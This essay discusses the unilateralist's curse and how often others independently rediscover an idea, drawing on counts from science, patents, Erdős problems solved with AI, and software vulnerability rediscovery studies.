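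When several people keep a secret, any one of them can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a sports team planning a surprise party for its coach, which one player ruins by telling him. An official censor who can stop every publication has a veto, but one of several people who discover an idea does not, because the others can still publish it. Only a sole holder can suppress an idea by staying quiet, and then only until someone else finds it.

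### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good should become less likely to act or block alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias toward either. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is for the holders to pool what they know and discuss it. The essay on digital minds gives the example of ten groups, each with a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful plan. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake is about 35 percent. If internal and outside criticism cuts each group's error rate to 3 percent, that chance rises to about 74 percent. But discussion is a problem when the idea is an information hazard, because whether to tell more people may be the question in dispute. The holders also may not know who the others are, and well-informed people can still disagree after a long discussion.

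Holders can also defer to a law, an authority or a vote. They can keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If each holder is wrong about a harmful idea 10 percent of the time and everyone agrees to let the tallest person decide, the idea gets out 10 percent of the time, however many people hold it. If five holders take a majority vote instead, it gets out less than 1 percent of the time.

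Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of deference. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. National laws are less reliable because the country with the most permissive rules decides for the rest.

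Deciding who should vote is also hard. People who could have developed the idea but avoided it as too dangerous are not among the holders, so a vote among holders may lean toward release. Outsiders may suffer the consequences, but they can't judge a secret without learning it. In a footnote to an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that holders imagine how outsiders would vote if they already knew the idea. Holders who cannot contact one another can imagine a vote among themselves and release the idea only if they expect a majority to favor release. This helps even if their guesses are poor, as long as the most optimistic holders realize they are unusually optimistic.

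The third way, which requires no communication, is for each holder to set a higher bar for acting, as a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate of an item's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar when ideas are as likely to be good as bad and the errors in holders' estimates are as widely spread as the true values. A lone holder should act on any estimate above zero. With two holders, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only above 1. A holder who would publish a mildly beneficial-looking idea if alone should therefore hold it back when others have it too.

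### Holders who know about the curse

The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that fully rational holders would largely correct for the curse without being told to. It draws on Feddersen and Pesendorfer’s (1998) work in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

Suppose five people hold an idea that is equally likely to be good or bad to release, and each judges correctly nine times in ten. One of them thinks release would be good. This person's choice matters only if the other four stay silent, so they need to consider only that case. If the others simply follow their own judgment, their silence means that all four think release would be bad. With one favorable opinion against four unfavorable ones, the chance that release is good is 1 in 730, so the person should stay silent.

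But the other four can reason the same way. If everyone would stay silent whatever they thought, no one can learn anything from the others' silence, and a favorable judgment is again a reason to publish. In the stable solution, each person who favors release publishes only some of the time, about half the time in this example. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved more generally that if identical people with the same goal cannot communicate, and all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the result by changing strategy alone.

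Applied to the five holders, the methods compare as follows:

| How five holders decide | A harmful idea gets out | A good idea stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each allows for the curse | 23% | 5% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority vote decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one of them can block release | 0.001% | 41% |

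Allowing for the curse nearly halves the chance of a harmful release and stops that chance from rising toward certainty as the group grows. With these figures, it never goes above about 24 percent, however many people hold the idea. However, good ideas stay secret more often. A majority vote is far better on both counts because it uses all five opinions, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* accepts this. The essay therefore expands on Bostrom and colleagues' third method, which they thought too demanding for most people, more than it objects to their work.

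Whether people reason this way is an empirical question. The essay cites research in which firms bidding in federal auctions adjusted well for the winner's curse. But those firms had money at stake and could learn from repeated bids, whereas few people decide more than once whether to release a dangerous idea.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often acted when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. Reluctance to bear sole responsibility for a bad result made them more cautious, but usually not cautious enough. It did reduce the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Someone who discovers a frightening idea with one or two colleagues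 may therefore be less likely to act rashly than the model predicts.

People seem to adjust very little for the size of the group. Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a simulation based on one of these experiments, in which players chose how confident they needed to be before imposing a choice on their group. When a penny is at stake, simulated players require about 76 percent confidence in a group of three and 77 percent in a group of fifty, while the best threshold rises from about 75 to 97 percent. These figures are one programmer's approximations of the original data, but the gap in the group of fifty is large.

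### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favor their principle. Much of what people now call progress began with dissenters whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In the 2013 draft, they admitted that the principle embarrassingly seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. The published paper drops Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

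*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, builds on this concession. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people who act alone already face peer pressure, lost funding, lawsuits and sometimes prison, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree. If so, a conscious effort to conform would make them too cautious.

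But most of these heroes are poor tests of the principle. Schindler and Tubman acted against people whose goals they rejected, while the model covers only people who share a goal. A commenter on the essay makes the same objection to the cases of Galileo and Ellsberg. Semmelweis fits better, since other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live, but his case is still imperfect because a hospital that tried handwashing could always stop.

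Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. Humanity may also have been lucky. The 2013 draft compares the record of science to one long bet on innovation that many people joined and that happened to pay off, so its many successes are not independent evidence that the bet was wise. The curse may also have done good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. If so, removing it would make matters worse wherever that deference survives. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that deference has weakened in science, where prizes now reward originality, but they do not measure it.

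The historical objection is weakest for dangerous ideas. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* concedes that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it argues that people already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Another commenter suggests separating opinion from action to keep the benefits of dissent: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A vote is useful only if the voters have thought for themselves, so a group that discourages unpopular opinions loses much of the benefit of voting.

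Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even if rivals have seen the same molecule and rejected it, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Most new businesses fail, but society gains when people try to start them. Institutions often let optimists act and then limit the damage from their mistakes.

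Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. The inventor of leaded gasoline needed to take more care than usual because governments in the 1920s could not control pollution effectively. By the same reasoning, the curse is a serious concern for an idea that anyone can use as soon as they read it, but less so for one that needs years of costly development, because other people then have time to notice the danger and intervene.

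### What the curse means for someone who feels alone

A discoverer who really is the only holder of an idea doesn't need to correct for the unilateralist's curse, because there is no group whose most optimistic member will decide. They may still misjudge the idea. If they stay silent, they must do so because of their own assessment of its likely harms and benefits.

The unilateralist's curse is real when many people hold an idea, but one person's silence does little to prevent its release. Suppose ten people hold a harmful idea and one of them decides never to publish it. If the other nine follow their own judgment, the chance of release falls only from 65 to 61 percent. All ten must stay silent to prevent release, so it is more useful to find the others and agree on a policy than to stay silent alone.

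The unilateralist's curse is mainly a warning to people who want to publish. A holder who already thinks the idea is too dangerous would stay silent anyway. But with several holders, someone else may well publish, which gives the silent holder a reason to warn defenders early.

Discoverers usually do not know how many others have their idea. Suppose a discoverer favors publishing, judges correctly nine times in ten, as before, and thinks it equally likely that they are alone or that nine others have the idea and will follow their own judgment. In the cases where the discoverer's choice matters, the chance that release is good falls from 90 percent to about 87 percent. The drop is small because their choice matters mainly when they are alone. If they are 95 percent sure that the nine others exist, the chance falls to about 52 percent. A catastrophic harm would justify a higher bar for release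 in either case, but the curse greatly strengthens the argument for silence only when the discoverer is nearly sure that others have the idea.

A discoverer who believes nobody else has the idea can defend silence by citing the unilateralist's curse only if they expect others to find it later. Suppose someone does so every five years on average, and each later finder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing. The first discoverer's silence would then delay publication by about fifty years on average. Nearly all of that delay depends on the restraint of strangers. If half of the later finders would publish without concern for the harm, the average delay falls to about nine years.

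## Counts: how often others make the same discovery

A discoverer who stays silent needs to know how soon someone else would find the same idea. Researchers can seldom measure this directly, except in a few special cases such as hidden software flaws. Once a discovery is public, others who could have made it stop looking. Researchers have instead counted how often two people make the same discovery at about the same time. Their answers range from one patent in 5,000 to more than half of all major inventions, and much of the disagreement comes from which discoveries they counted.

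### Lists without a denominator

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The most familiar cases are calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed, and evolution by natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each proposed. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians, engineers, lawyers and Marxists had independently observed that such "multiples" are common. They had been doing so for at least a century and a half without taking the observation any further.

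A list of this kind proves that independent discovery happens, but working out how often it happens also requires a count of the discoveries that only one person made. Merton's 261 cases would be most of the total if science had produced 300 discoveries, but almost none of it if science had produced a million. The compilers were also looking for matches, and historians have probably searched hardest for the rivals of famous people. Merton also pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. The lists therefore can't show how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

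Merton nevertheless went much further, proposing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples," including those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, rivals were usually working toward the same discovery and stopped when the first person published. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again. Merton also argued that scientists worry so much about priority that they must expect someone else to get there first, which the historian John Hedley Brooke considers among his more plausible arguments. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber identified more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Freud's biographer had written that the subject bored him.

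Cavendish is a useful case because his silence left his discoveries for others to make. But a discovery that someone kept private and nobody repeated would often leave no trace, so the known cases are biased toward Merton's view. Scientists' fear of being beaten to a discovery is weaker evidence, since people can fear rivals who do not exist. Merton's view is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that an unknown rival would have made the same discovery.

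Merton himself accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. He thought that one scientist of genius did the work of many lesser ones, so without that person a discovery might have to wait until many others had tried. He also warned funders that if they tried to avoid waste by paying only one team to work on each problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" within a given period. For a dangerous idea, the same reasoning supports Bostrom's suggestion of investing less in the search.

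### Rates from papers and patents

Several researchers have since counted both repeated and unrepeated discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects their results. The oldest comes from a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom conducted in the spring of 1966 and published in 1974. He asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work (now called getting scooped). Sixty-three percent said it had happened at least once, and 16 percent said more than once.

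Hagstrom also asked about the project each scientist was working on at the time. For 1.2 percent, someone had already published the result. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and doubles the figure to about 2.5 percent per project. This fits the career figure fairly well, since someone who faces a 2.5 percent risk on each of forty projects has about a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once. The survey relied on scientists to judge whether a rival's work was the same as theirs, and the question about current projects would have missed any that scientists had already abandoned after being scooped.

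Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020) had better records. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists normally deposit a finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The archive shows when two teams have completed the same work without seeing each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins. Hill and Stein raised this figure by counting closely related proteins as the same, but their data would omit any team that heard about a rival and gave up before depositing anything.

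Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for repeated ideas in the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine, a field that often borrows concepts from elsewhere. They collected the technical terms used in papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new terms in papers from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, because one author can introduce a term in two papers, and suggests that 2 to 3 percent is more plausible. Two authors can also borrow the same term for different purposes.

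Other methods give much lower figures. Michaël Bikard (2020) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same parentheses, which suggests that they report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. But his method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing both are available in full. Most papers may have been ineligible, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often scientists make the same discovery.

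The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of 0.02 percent, less than a hundredth of the rate that Hill and Stein found for proteins.

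Clancy's calculation overcounts in one respect, because it treats every interference as a case of independent invention, although the patent office decided in 3.5 percent of them that the two claims did not conflict. But it also misses rivals who never applied for a patent, and an inventor who saw the other patent first had little reason to apply. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that science lets several teams share credit for a discovery, while the patent system does not. Scientists who come second can still publish, so their work is easier to count. The figure of 0.02 percent is therefore better evidence of how often inventors end up in a formal dispute than of how often they have the same idea.

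### The most famous inventions

Potter, who writes about the history of technology, drew a very different sample from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which aims to include only those with a profound and lasting effect on the world. He kept the roughly 190 inventions that dated from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had pursued each one. He found some kind of rival effort for 105 inventions (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), the rivals succeeded or came close.

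The larger figure includes people who never built anything. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a transistor-like device in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own, but the materials of the time would almost certainly not have allowed him to make one work. Potter counts such a description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, but not a mere wish for the device. He also counts serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded with the same approach.

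The 72 cases are better evidence that someone else would have made the invention. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each built a working jet engine in the late 1930s. Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. People in England and Scotland had tried more than thirty times to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick operated his in 1831, and Patrick Bell had already built one that worked.

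It is hard to establish so long afterward whether inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanizing rubber, but apparently only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's product. Potter tried to exclude cases like this, and in others he relied on historians who described the efforts as independent. He acknowledges that he probably made some mistakes, but he would have to be wrong about a great many of the 72 to bring the rate near 3 percent, or about six inventions.

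Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, and no large difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. This is mildly surprising, since communication became much faster over the period and could have warned inventors away from one another's work. But the number of inventions in each decade is small, and the share with more than one success may have fallen in the twentieth century.

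### Why important ideas have more finders

Clancy and Potter both say their figures differ because more people search for obviously valuable ideas. A random scientific paper or patent is rarely important, so few people would have produced the same one. Potter's list contains only inventions that mattered, and many of them solved problems that people already knew were expensive or deadly, such as lamps setting off explosions in mines.

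Protein research provides the clearest evidence. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only facts that biologists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew more research groups. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved also averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other papers. The prediction is stronger evidence than these citation counts, because when two papers cover the same protein, attention to one can spread to the other.

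Similarly, Hagstrom's survey found that scientists with more citations were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them, even among those who had published equally often. Valuable patents, such as those whose owners keep paying to renew them, also more often lead patent examiners to reject later applications.

To see what such rates would mean over a longer period, Clancy assumes that a project takes a year and that a researcher drops it. If the chance of getting scooped was 2 to 3 percent, he reasons, that is also the chance that someone else will publish the idea in each later year. After twenty years, the probability that nobody has done so is 0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 percent. At 10 percent a year it is only 12 percent. Extending his calculation to shorter periods gives these figures:

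| Chance of rediscovery each year | Still unfound after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until half are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 |

Clancy chose the 10 percent figure to illustrate what might happen with an important idea, and nobody has measured it. The lower figures are also uncertain. If a project takes two years, a 2 to 3 percent chance of getting scooped is only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, and 74 to 82 percent of ideas would remain undiscovered after twenty years. The rate could also rise as researchers learn more about related topics, or fall as they lose interest in the subject.

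A single average also hides large differences between ideas. Suppose a quarter of ideas have many searchers and a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, and the rest have a 0.5 percent chance. The average is about 2.9 percent, close to the rate for proteins. If every idea had that average rate, 56 percent would remain unfound after twenty years, but with the mixture 71 percent would, and hardly any of those would come from the first group. A discoverer who relied on the average would underestimate the chance of rediscovery for an idea in the first group and overestimate it for one in the second.

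Potter's figures are harder to turn into an annual rate because he did not limit how far apart the rival efforts could be. If rivals typically had five years before they heard of the first success and stopped, a 38 percent share would imply about 9 percent a year. If they had twenty years, it would imply a little over 2 percent. His count fits Clancy's guess about important ideas, but it also fits a much lower rate over a longer time.

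Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people look for them and a missed one could stay missed for decades. Potter replies that his list includes such ideas, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate inventions that people had recognized as important beforehand from the rest. The list also leaves out any important invention that everybody missed.

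Others are more likely to rediscover a frightening idea if they already wanted what it provides. If armies, companies or criminals have been looking for such a capability for years, a yearly chance of about 10 percent is a more sensible guess than 2 percent. The lower rates are a better guide for an idea that answers a question nobody was asking. The discoverer's alarm is not enough to show that others were looking, because it usually began after the discovery, when the idea's importance was easy to see.

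### What happened when scientists lost contact

Wars and political divisions have sometimes separated groups of scientists for years, which provides a rough check on these rates. If discoveries follow a fixed schedule, the separated groups should continue to find much the same things, but if discoveries depend heavily on particular people, the groups' findings should increasingly differ.

The First World War divided scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. They also compared paper titles. Before the war, the title of an American paper on electricity, for example, resembled the closest German titles about as much as the closest American ones. During the war,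 the resemblance to enemy papers' titles declined every year and did not fully recover afterward.

This result counts against the strongest version of Merton's claim, but the test is limited. Titles show what scientists were studying but not what they found, and governments at war may have given their scientists different problems. The period was also short. At 2 to 3 percent a year, researchers on one side would have repeated only about 8 to 11 percent of the other's discoveries in four years, so a permanent difference between the two would be hard to distinguish from a delay.

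The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov produced important results on probability from the 1930s and trained a generation of students, including Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians worked far less in the fields the two men developed than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that Diaconis had been unable to solve for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who seemed likely to know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

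Other results did appear on both sides. *Discovering the Discovered* (2006), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, gives the example of the American Stephen Cook and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who independently proved a founding theorem about which problems are hard for computers. Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform American work. The total number of papers and their citations changed little. If researchers duplicate only 2 or 3 percent of one another's discoveries each year, and almost nothing had crossed the border, Americans should have met a large body of unfamiliar work and gained a great deal from it.

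Perhaps the most important Soviet ideas had already reached the West, or Americans had found them independently. To find out, Clancy proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never circulated abroad and checking how many had an American equivalent. Until someone does this, we can't use the Cold War to estimate how often capable people miss an important idea, though it does show that they can miss a good one for decades.

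### How often a "new" idea is already known

Simultaneous discovery matters to a discoverer who is first, but many people who think they are first are late. Patent records show this error, because examiners must reject any claim to an invention that someone has already described. Clancy cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2014) of 1.4 million US applications decided between 2001 and 2012. Examiners rejected 56 percent of them at some stage for lack of novelty.

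That figure greatly overstates how many applicants had reinvented something. An application usually makes several claims, and an examiner may object to only one. Applicants also have an incentive to start with a very broad claim and narrow it if the examiner objects, so a rejection may just be part of negotiating the claim's scope. Some applicants have seen the earlier patent and are trying to patent a slight variation of it. The office ultimately refused only 32 percent of the applications, many of them for other reasons, such as obviousness.

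Clancy uses these numbers to estimate how often later applicants reinvent a given patent. In a separate sample of 1.4 million US patents from 1999 to 2007, examiners used about 14 percent as grounds for rejecting an application during the following decade. At most 57 percent of such rejections (32 divided by 56) would have ended the application, assuming that every refusal in the Frakes and Wasserman data was for lack of novelty. Multiplying 14 percent by 57 percent gives 8 percent per decade, or about 0.8 percent a year. Copying inflates this estimate, but it may still be too low, because an inventor who searches the records and finds the earlier patent will often give up without applying.

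In 2000 the US patent office began to publish most applications after eighteen months. It had previously kept them private until it granted a patent, which could take years. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that earlier publication reduced the number of applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5 to 15 percent. Most of the overlap must have had other causes, probably including poor searches and deliberate imitation.

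Sometimes even a good search would miss earlier discoveries of the same idea. In 1996 Rakesh Vohra and Dean Foster published a theorem about choosing among forecasters, and later learned that others had discovered it at least 16 times since the 1950s. According to The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006), Vohra said that none of them had realized their work was unoriginal. Each had given the result a different name, including "Controlled Random Walks," "On Pseudo Games" and "Universal Portfolios." Search engines of the time matched words, so someone who had just invented one of these names had no way to guess the others.

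The theorem is about someone who must repeatedly choose among n strategies without knowing which will turn out best. If they choose by a suitable random rule, they will do almost as well, on average, as if they had always used the best single strategy. The shortfall is called regret. In a comment on *Discovering the Discovered*, Vohra wrote that fifteen of the sixteen papers prove this theorem or a special case of it, and that the other, by David Blackwell, proves something more general.

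But some of the later versions improved on the original. Another commenter explained that in the original method, from the 1950s, the number of rounds needed to bring average regret down to a small amount ε grows in proportion to n/ε², where n is the number of strategies. In versions from machine learning, it grows in proportion to (log n)/ε². The difference hardly matters for two strategies, but for a million, n is 1,000,000 while its natural logarithm is about 14. Someone who learns that their dangerous idea is old should therefore also ask whether their own version makes it much faster or easier to use.

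People sometimes repeat earlier work even when it is easy to find. The New York Times describes 64 clinical trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces the need for blood transfusions during surgery. All of them tested the same question and got the same answer, and a researcher could have found the earlier ones by typing the drug's name into a medical database. One doctor who ran such a trial said that he had read the earlier studies but did not think they settled the matter for every kind of surgery. Many people who reach the same conclusion can also all miss the same danger. A later analysis of 4,374 patients suggested that aprotinin might increase the risk of heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure, which the small trials could not have detected.

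### The Erdős problems

The best recent evidence on people mistaking known ideas for new ones comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website that marks each as open or solved. Both the questions and their answers are scattered through a huge literature, so a question marked "open" may already have a solution that Bloom and his readers do not know about.

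*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind used Gemini to examine 700 problems with that label. The system first filtered its own attempts, and human experts then graded 200 answers. Sixty-three were technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully settled a problem. Eight of those 13 problems, or about 62 percent, had not really been open, because the literature already contained solutions. The solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

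The researchers had already lowered their count of new solutions from six to five after reclassifying one as a rediscovery, and they described the search for earlier work as a major difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives a later tally of four new solutions and nine old ones, or 69 percent already known. Each correction moved a result from new to old, as one should expect, because a search can find an earlier paper but can never prove that none exists.

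The system settled the problems it found easiest, which are also the ones an earlier mathematician was most likely to have solved in passing, so we can't conclude that two thirds of all the open problems have forgotten solutions. Feng and colleagues suggest that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for the AI, since the figure combines new proofs with solutions found in old papers and relies on a label that nobody had checked for every problem.

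The same survey summarizes a broader record, a public wiki kept by the mathematician Terence Tao. In 61 entries, an AI system produced a result with little human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In another 25, someone found such work afterward, so about 29 percent of the results that looked new at first had a precedent. That share is much lower than in the DeepMind study, but both can only rise as people keep searching.

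Individual cases show how easily people make the mistake. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used an AI model to solve Problem 333. He said that, to the best of their knowledge, no AI had resolved an Erdős problem on its own before. Within hours, another user of the site pointed to a solution that Erdős had published in 1977. Barreto admitted that this was the second time it had happened to him, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

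An experienced mathematician may notice signs that a problem listed as open has already been solved. Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that several of the problems "looked too approachable" to have remained open, and that with enough searching he would find a published solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that an AI model helped them find solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial progress on ten more. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved. An outsider with an idea that seems easy and powerful should likewise suspect that someone else has already had it.

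The label is more reliable for famous problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Nine leading mathematicians examined the proof, and it was new. So many experts had followed the problem for decades that a forgotten solution was very unlikely. A discoverer can be fairly confident that an idea is new if it answers a question that specialists have publicly failed to answer, but many of those specialists are also potential rivals.

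These cases are evidence about novelty more than about independent discovery. Feng and colleagues warn that an AI system may reproduce a proof from its training data without any sign that it has done so, which they call "subconscious plagiarism." People do something similar. *Discovering the Discovered* recounts how its author reproved theorems from talks he had attended and papers he had reviewed. A person who is sure that an idea is their own may have heard it years ago, in which case others in the audience heard it too.

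AI may also be raising the rate of rediscovery above older estimates. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he was surprised how many of the early AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved, or five to six a month. Between the end of October 2025 and early August 2026, the number of problems not marked open rose from 420 to 565, or about sixteen a month. The comparison is rough, because the list grew by about 110 problems and some of the solutions were old. But if AI tripled a rediscovery rate of 3 percent a year, the share of ideas not rediscovered after twenty years would fall from 54 to about 15 percent. The increase should be smaller for ideas that take laboratory work to confirm and for questions nobody has thought to ask an AI.

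## Security records: how often a hidden software flaw is found again

Software maintainers keep the kind of records that historians of science lack. When someone reports a flaw, the maintainers can test whether it is real, and they log the date. If someone else reports the same flaw, they usually mark the report as a duplicate or credit both finders. Researchers can therefore count both the flaws that only one person found and those that several people found. These discoveries can also be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to use a flaw to steal data or take over a computer.

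Duplicate reports of a flaw appear in the records only between the first report and the maintainers' announcement of a fix, because after that nobody has much reason to report it again. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) call this period the rediscovery window in *Taking Stock*. The records also leave out criminals and intelligence agencies that find a flaw and keep it for themselves.

A zero-day flaw is one with no publicly released fix, named for the number of days the software's maker has known about it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that this practice assumes discovery is scarce. If someone else finds the flaw during that period, users are exposed to an attack they know nothing about.

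Governments sometimes keep a flaw secret so they can use it for spying. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep a flaw or report it. The rediscovery rate is central to that decision because a flaw that works against foreign computers usually works against American ones too, and anyone else who finds it could use it against them.

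### Estimates from before AI-assisted searching

Andy Ozment made the first estimate in 2005. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company credited more than one finder just under 8 percent of the time.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained a rare private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw, such as its type or the software it affected, reliably indicated whether its exploit would be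 short-lived or long-lived.

Herr and his coauthors published their much larger count a few months later. They took more than 2,600 flaws from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They kept only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, where they also accepted those of medium severity. They then calculated what share had at least one duplicate from a different party, counting each flaw once no matter how many duplicates it had.

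| Study | What counted as a second discovery | Flaws examined | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft credited more than one finder | Bulletins from 2002 to 2004 | Just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | An outsider found and disclosed a privately held flaw | More than 200 exploits | 5.7% after a year |
| Herr and colleagues, all projects | Two parties reported the flaw separately | More than 2,600 | 12.7% |
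| Chrome only | Same | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android only | Same | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL only | Same | 57 | 3.5% |

The 12.7 percent is a corrected figure. In July 2017, CyberScoop's *Study: Zero-days rediscovered much faster* gave the original range as 15 to 20 percent a year. Herr and his coauthors had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database, but Google's automated testing system had generated some of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After checking the records by hand, they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, to 10.8 and 14 percent.

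### Why the estimates disagree

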